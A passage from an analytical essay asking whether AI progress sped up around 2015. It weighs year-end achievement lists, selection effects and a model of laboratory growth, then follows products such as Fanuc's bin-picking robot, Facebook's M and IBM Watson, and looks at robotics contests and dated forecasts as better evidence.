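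The years just before 2021 may be another example. Private investment in AI grew by only 5.7 percent in 2019 and 9.3 percent in 2020, and the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. Yet Stanford HAI described language systems as improving so quickly that they were outgrowing the tests. Investment isn't the same as use, but anyone judging progress by the number of new AI companies would have thought the field was slowing.

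Adoption and research progress are somewhat connected, since successful products bring in money, data and researchers. Dean argued in 2022 that shared software speeds up the whole field by making it easier for people to build on each other's work. He also reported that researchers posted 32 times as many machine-learning papers in 2018 as in 2009. That is an average doubling time of 1.8 years, which fits either steady or accelerating growth. More use in 2015 could plausibly have led to faster progress a few years later, but the rise in AI hiring was too recent to have affected error rates by December 2015.

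## Can a trend be read from a list of company achievements?

A list of a year's achievements can show what AI systems could do by the end of that year, but not whether progress was faster than the year before. That comparison would require counting both years' achievements in the same way and knowing how many attempts had failed. Journalists and companies described 2014, 2015 and 2016 in much the same terms, so their lists give no sign of a change of pace.

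### Descriptions and results

Clark's company news covers work at very different stages. Facebook had built its image describer and Microsoft had shown its Skype translator, but Preferred Networks was still working on its robot software and IBM had only named a growth area. Clark gave no error rate, price or number of users for any of them, so a reader couldn't tell a product in daily use from a demonstration that had worked a few times.

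Most of Mallah's examples come from research papers, which makes them easier to check. For example, he wrote that a Berkeley robot matched human dexterity and speed at jobs like screwing a cap on a bottle, and that it refined its technique "after just a few tries". *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) reports more modest success rates.

| Task | Positions used in training | New positions | Visual distractions |
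|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Fitting a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% |

With clutter in view, the robot screwed on the cap in 25 of 40 attempts, or 62.5 percent. Few people would fail that often. Learning the task took 288 trials and three to four hours, most of it computing time. The result was still an advance, because the robot succeeded in only 27.5 percent of the cluttered attempts when the researchers trained the vision part in advance instead of together with the movements.

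The geometry system Mallah cites matched the average American 11th-grader, but that comparison sounds more impressive than the system's score. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that it scored 61 percent on practice questions, and *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (2017) reports that the best systems scored 49 percent on standard SAT geometry questions.

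Lists of company achievements rarely include failed attempts. In 2015 Amazon held a contest in which robots had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from warehouse shelves. *What Robots and AI Learned in 2015* (Knight, 2015) reported that the winner picked ten. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) gives the results of all 26 teams. Together they picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, and about half of the teams scored zero. The success rate was 83 percent for the winner and 12 percent for all teams combined, but a year-end list is likely to include only the winner's.

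### The lists for 2014, 2015 and 2016

MIT Technology Review (2014) published its own review of AI the year before Clark's article. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), reviewed 2016, and the technology site Synced (2017) ranked that year's top ten milestones.

| Year | Source | Description of the year | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MIT Technology Review | "Major strides" in machine learning | Matching faces, describing scenes, Microsoft's assistant Cortana |
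| 2015 | Clark | A landmark year | Atari games, describing images, translation in Skype |
| 2015 | Mallah | Impressive and accelerating | Geometry questions, invented images, robot skills |
| 2016 | Hassabis and colleagues | "A big year" | AlphaGo |
| 2016 | Synced | The year deep learning "stepped into the scene" | Go, speech transcription, translation |

Readers could not put these descriptions in order without their dates. Synced dates the arrival of deep learning to 2016, one year after the year Clark called a landmark and four years after AlexNet. *2017 Will Be the Year of AI* (Lashinsky, 2016), published on 30 December 2016, singled out the following year.

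Counting the entries wouldn't help either, because the compilers used different rules and a top-ten list has ten entries however good the year was. MIT Technology Review included Google's purchase of DeepMind for more than $600 million and Baidu's hiring of the researcher Andrew Ng, both signs of money entering the field. Mallah left out company deals and also some early discoveries he expected to prove more revolutionary than anything he listed.

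The same line of work can also appear on several years' lists. Google's system for describing scenes in short sentences was on the 2014 list, and Facebook's system for describing images to blind people was on Clark's. Facebook's system was a new and valuable use, but much of the technical advance had come a year earlier. DeepMind showed its game-playing software at a conference in 2013 and made the cover of Nature with it in 2015. AlphaGo won its match in October 2015, but the win counted towards 2016 because DeepMind didn't announce it until January.

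A list of failures chosen for effect shows the trend no better than a list of achievements does. Quartz's *2015 was another year of dumb robots* (2015) covers robots that fell over while opening doors, a useless office chatbot and a machine that served breakfast badly. It concludes that 2014 had been "just as bad". Someone with only this list might think that AI had made no progress for two years, which the error rates for images and speech clearly contradict.

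### If the number of laboratories doubles

A growing field produces more good news even if nobody in it works any faster. Suppose there are 50 laboratories, each of which tries four projects a year, and one project in ten succeeds. If *L* is the number of laboratories, *k* the projects per laboratory and *p* the chance of success, the expected number of successes is

successes = *L* × *k* × *p*

The next year there are 100 laboratories. The newcomers choose new problems, and everybody is as productive as before.

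| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 50 | 100 |
| Projects | 200 | 400 |
| Successes | 20 | 40 |
| Failures | 180 | 360 |
| Success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly cut in errors on a typical problem | 25% | 25% |

If the number of lines of research doubles, a journalist who reports every success will have twice as much to write about, even if no single line is moving faster. If companies also become keener to announce their results, the number of stories will more than double.

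A list of fixed length also looks more impressive when there are more projects to choose from. If the quality of the 200 projects follows a bell curve, the best will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average and the tenth best about 1.7. With 400 projects from the same curve, these figures rise to about 3.0 and 2.0. The top ten improve for the same reason that a team's best score improves when it submits more versions of one system.

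Whether 40 successes in a year instead of 20 counts as faster progress depends on how the pace of AI is defined. It does if pace means the number of new things the whole field achieves in a year, however many laboratories it took. Someone waiting for software to do any of a hundred useful jobs would care about that number. In the argument about selection, pace means the rate of improvement on a given problem. Clark introduced Dean's remark as being about "the pace of advancement in AI", which fits either definition.

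Counting successes is a reasonable way to define progress for some purposes, such as estimating how many industries AI will reach. It is less useful for predicting when a particular hard problem will be solved. The count also works only if the successes are different from each other and roughly equal in importance. If 20 laboratories build the same image describer, users gain little from the last 19. Even if Dean meant this count, Clark gave no 2014 figure to compare it with.

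The example also assumes that laboratories don't help each other. If they do, as Mallah thought, more laboratories could speed up each line of research. But the faster progress would show up on fixed tests, and neither ImageNet nor telephone speech shows a lasting speedup around 2015.

### What became of the products

The robot software on Clark's list reached the market. In December 2015 Fanuc and Preferred Networks showed a robot arm picking metal cylinders out of a jumbled pile. Alpeyev (2015), in *Zero to Expert in Eight Hours*, wrote that its skill had been "about zero" eight hours earlier. It had learned by trial and error and was now 90 percent accurate, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story. Eight robots sharing what they learned needed only an hour to learn the task.

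An accuracy of 90 percent after one night is remarkable, but it would be inconvenient in a factory, where a robot that makes a thousand attempts in a shift would fail a hundred times. Fanuc began shipping a product called AI Bin Picking in April 2018, more than two years after the demonstration. Preferred Networks' *FANUC’s new AI functions utilizing machine learning and deep learning* (2018) traced the product to the alliance that the two firms had formed in 2015. The software learns which part to pick next, which saves much of the manual setup and, according to the announcement, gives success rates that previously required detailed tuning by experienced operators. The announcement has no figures for picking success or sales, so it shows that the demonstration led to a product but not how well the product worked or sold.

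Preferred Networks also did well in the second Amazon contest, in 2016, using two Fanuc arms. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) lists the company with 105 points in the picking task, the same as the winner. It ranked lower only because its first successful pick came 37 seconds later.

Facebook's assistant M did not last as long. Facebook launched it in 2015 for a small group of Messenger users, who could ask it to book a restaurant, for example. That December, Quartz listed M as a disappointment because people were handling the requests that the software couldn't. Facebook planned to train the software on each request so that it would gradually take over from the people.

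Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. In a statement quoted in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), it said it had learned a lot and was using the results in other AI projects. M never became a mass product. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* gives about 2,000 users, and Best Practice AI's *Facebook shuts down its virtual assistant chabot experiment* gives 10,000. The Best Practice AI page also repeats an estimate that the software never handled more than 30 percent of the work. That estimate is shaky, but it is consistent with M still depending on people when it closed.

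IBM's Watson was a much larger disappointment. It had beaten two "Jeopardy!" champions in 2011, and the 2014 list described a version as "close" to helping doctors choose cancer treatments from genomic data. In 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that it was struggling in health care. In February 2017, an audit of the MD Anderson cancer centre's $62 million partnership with IBM found the results lacking, according to ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* (2017).

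Another version, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that the system's advice came entirely from its human trainers, who laboriously entered how to treat patients with particular characteristics. IBM's executives replied that the system was in its infancy, was improving rapidly and already saved doctors time.

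In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and software from its Watson Health business to an investment firm. The reported price was more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, 2022). According to reports from a year earlier, the unit had yearly revenue of about $1 billion and was losing money (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022).

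M and Watson for Oncology both relied on human labour, which is easily left out of a short description of an AI achievement. Their failure doesn't show that research had slowed, since a product can fail because of its price, its customers or a poor choice of task. Three products also don't give a success rate for 2015, but they show how long it can take to find out whether a product will last. A fair comparison of 2014 and 2015 based on which products lasted would have to wait several years and allow each year's products the same time.

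The wait can be much longer for self-driving cars. MIT Technology Review's summary of Knight's article called 2015 the year that they "became a commercial reality". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. The year of the breakthrough depends on whether one counts the first demonstration, the first paying customer or general use.

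### Sellers and recruiters as sources

Several of Clark's sources earned money from the trend they described. CrowdFlower sold data for AI research, DiffBot sold tools that used AI to collect data from websites, and Preferred Networks sold AI software. Large companies also wanted to hire researchers, which is easier for a company that seems to be at the centre of a breakthrough. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2014 that striking results had led these companies to "compete fiercely" for researchers.

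Universities compete for attention too. MIT News (2015) listed the year's highlights from the university's computer science laboratory and wrote that MIT's team had finished "mere inches away from winning" a robot contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. But Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) ranks the team sixth.

Repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. Robotiq, which makes robot parts, recommends Clark's article in its *2015 in review* and repeats Dean's comparison with animals developing eyes. A reader who found both pages might count two sources, but Robotiq's page only repeats what Dean, a Google engineer, had told a journalist.

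People inside companies often know the most, and their interest in the outcome doesn't prove that they exaggerate. In the Fanuc story, the seller was more careful than the press. The NZ Herald wrote that a veteran engineer would need several days to write a program that approached the robot's accuracy. Shohei Hido, the chief research officer of Preferred Networks, said in MIT Technology Review's *This Factory Robot Learns a New Job Overnight* (2016) that the result was "almost the same" as an expert's program.

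Brooks (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complained that 2015 had brought an endless supply of news stories about AI, "as distinct from news itself". He considered the progress in deep learning real and thought speech recognition was noticeably better than it had been two or three years before. But he wrote that every breakthrough had been years in the making, and that there was no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of them. He gave no measurements either, so his disagreement with Dean is a difference of informed opinion.

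### Contests, forecasts and reports of failure

A repeated contest with results for every team avoids most of these problems. The DARPA Robotics Challenge held a trial round in 2013 and a final in June 2015. Robots had to drive a car, open a door and do other tasks that would be useful after a disaster.

| | 2013 trials | 2015 finals |
|---|---|---|
| Teams competing | 16 | 23 |
| Teams that scored | 13 | 19 |
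| Teams with more than half of the points | 3 | 10 |
| Time allowed | Half an hour per task | One hour for all eight tasks |
| Power | From a cable | Carried on board |

Between two rounds of the DARPA Challenge, the share of teams that earned more than half of the points rose from 19 to 43 percent, although the conditions were harder in the second. That is good evidence of fast improvement, even though only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, as Crowe (2015) reports in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*. However, two rounds can't show acceleration, and the rule change makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

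Amazon's contest has the same weakness. The average score of the ten best teams in the picking task rose by 38 percent between 2015 and 2016, but the top score fell from 148 to 105, probably because the organisers had made the shelves more cluttered.

Another remedy is to choose the list before the results are known. In February 2016 MIT Technology Review named ten technologies it expected to matter, and *10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2016* (2017) reported what had happened to them. Choosing in advance prevents people from listing only the winners, although in this case the magazine assessed its own choices. Comparing years would also require choosing problems of similar difficulty each time.

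Forecasts with dates can be checked in the same way if they are specific. Mallah ended his article by predicting that a program would finally dominate Go in 2016, and in March of that year AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. He also expected "some impressive dialogue systems" and more radical network designs, but developments in almost any year could satisfy those predictions. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates up to 2050, and he reviews them publicly, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*.

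If many events arrived earlier than forecast, that would be some evidence of acceleration, but the forecasters may have been too cautious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in Science News' *Year in review* that AlphaGo's win "happened much faster than people expected". The gap he describes depends as much on what people expected as on how quickly Go programs improved.

Reports of failure are most useful when they cover everyone who tried. A few weeks after the first Amazon contest, Correll and colleagues sent the teams 28 questions, and 25 of the 26 teams replied, including many that had scored nothing. Some had built too many parts from scratch and run out of time to make them reliable. Others had used ready-made software they couldn't adapt. If researchers had collected answers like these every year across many areas of AI, they could have calculated whether a typical attempt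 was becoming more likely to succeed.
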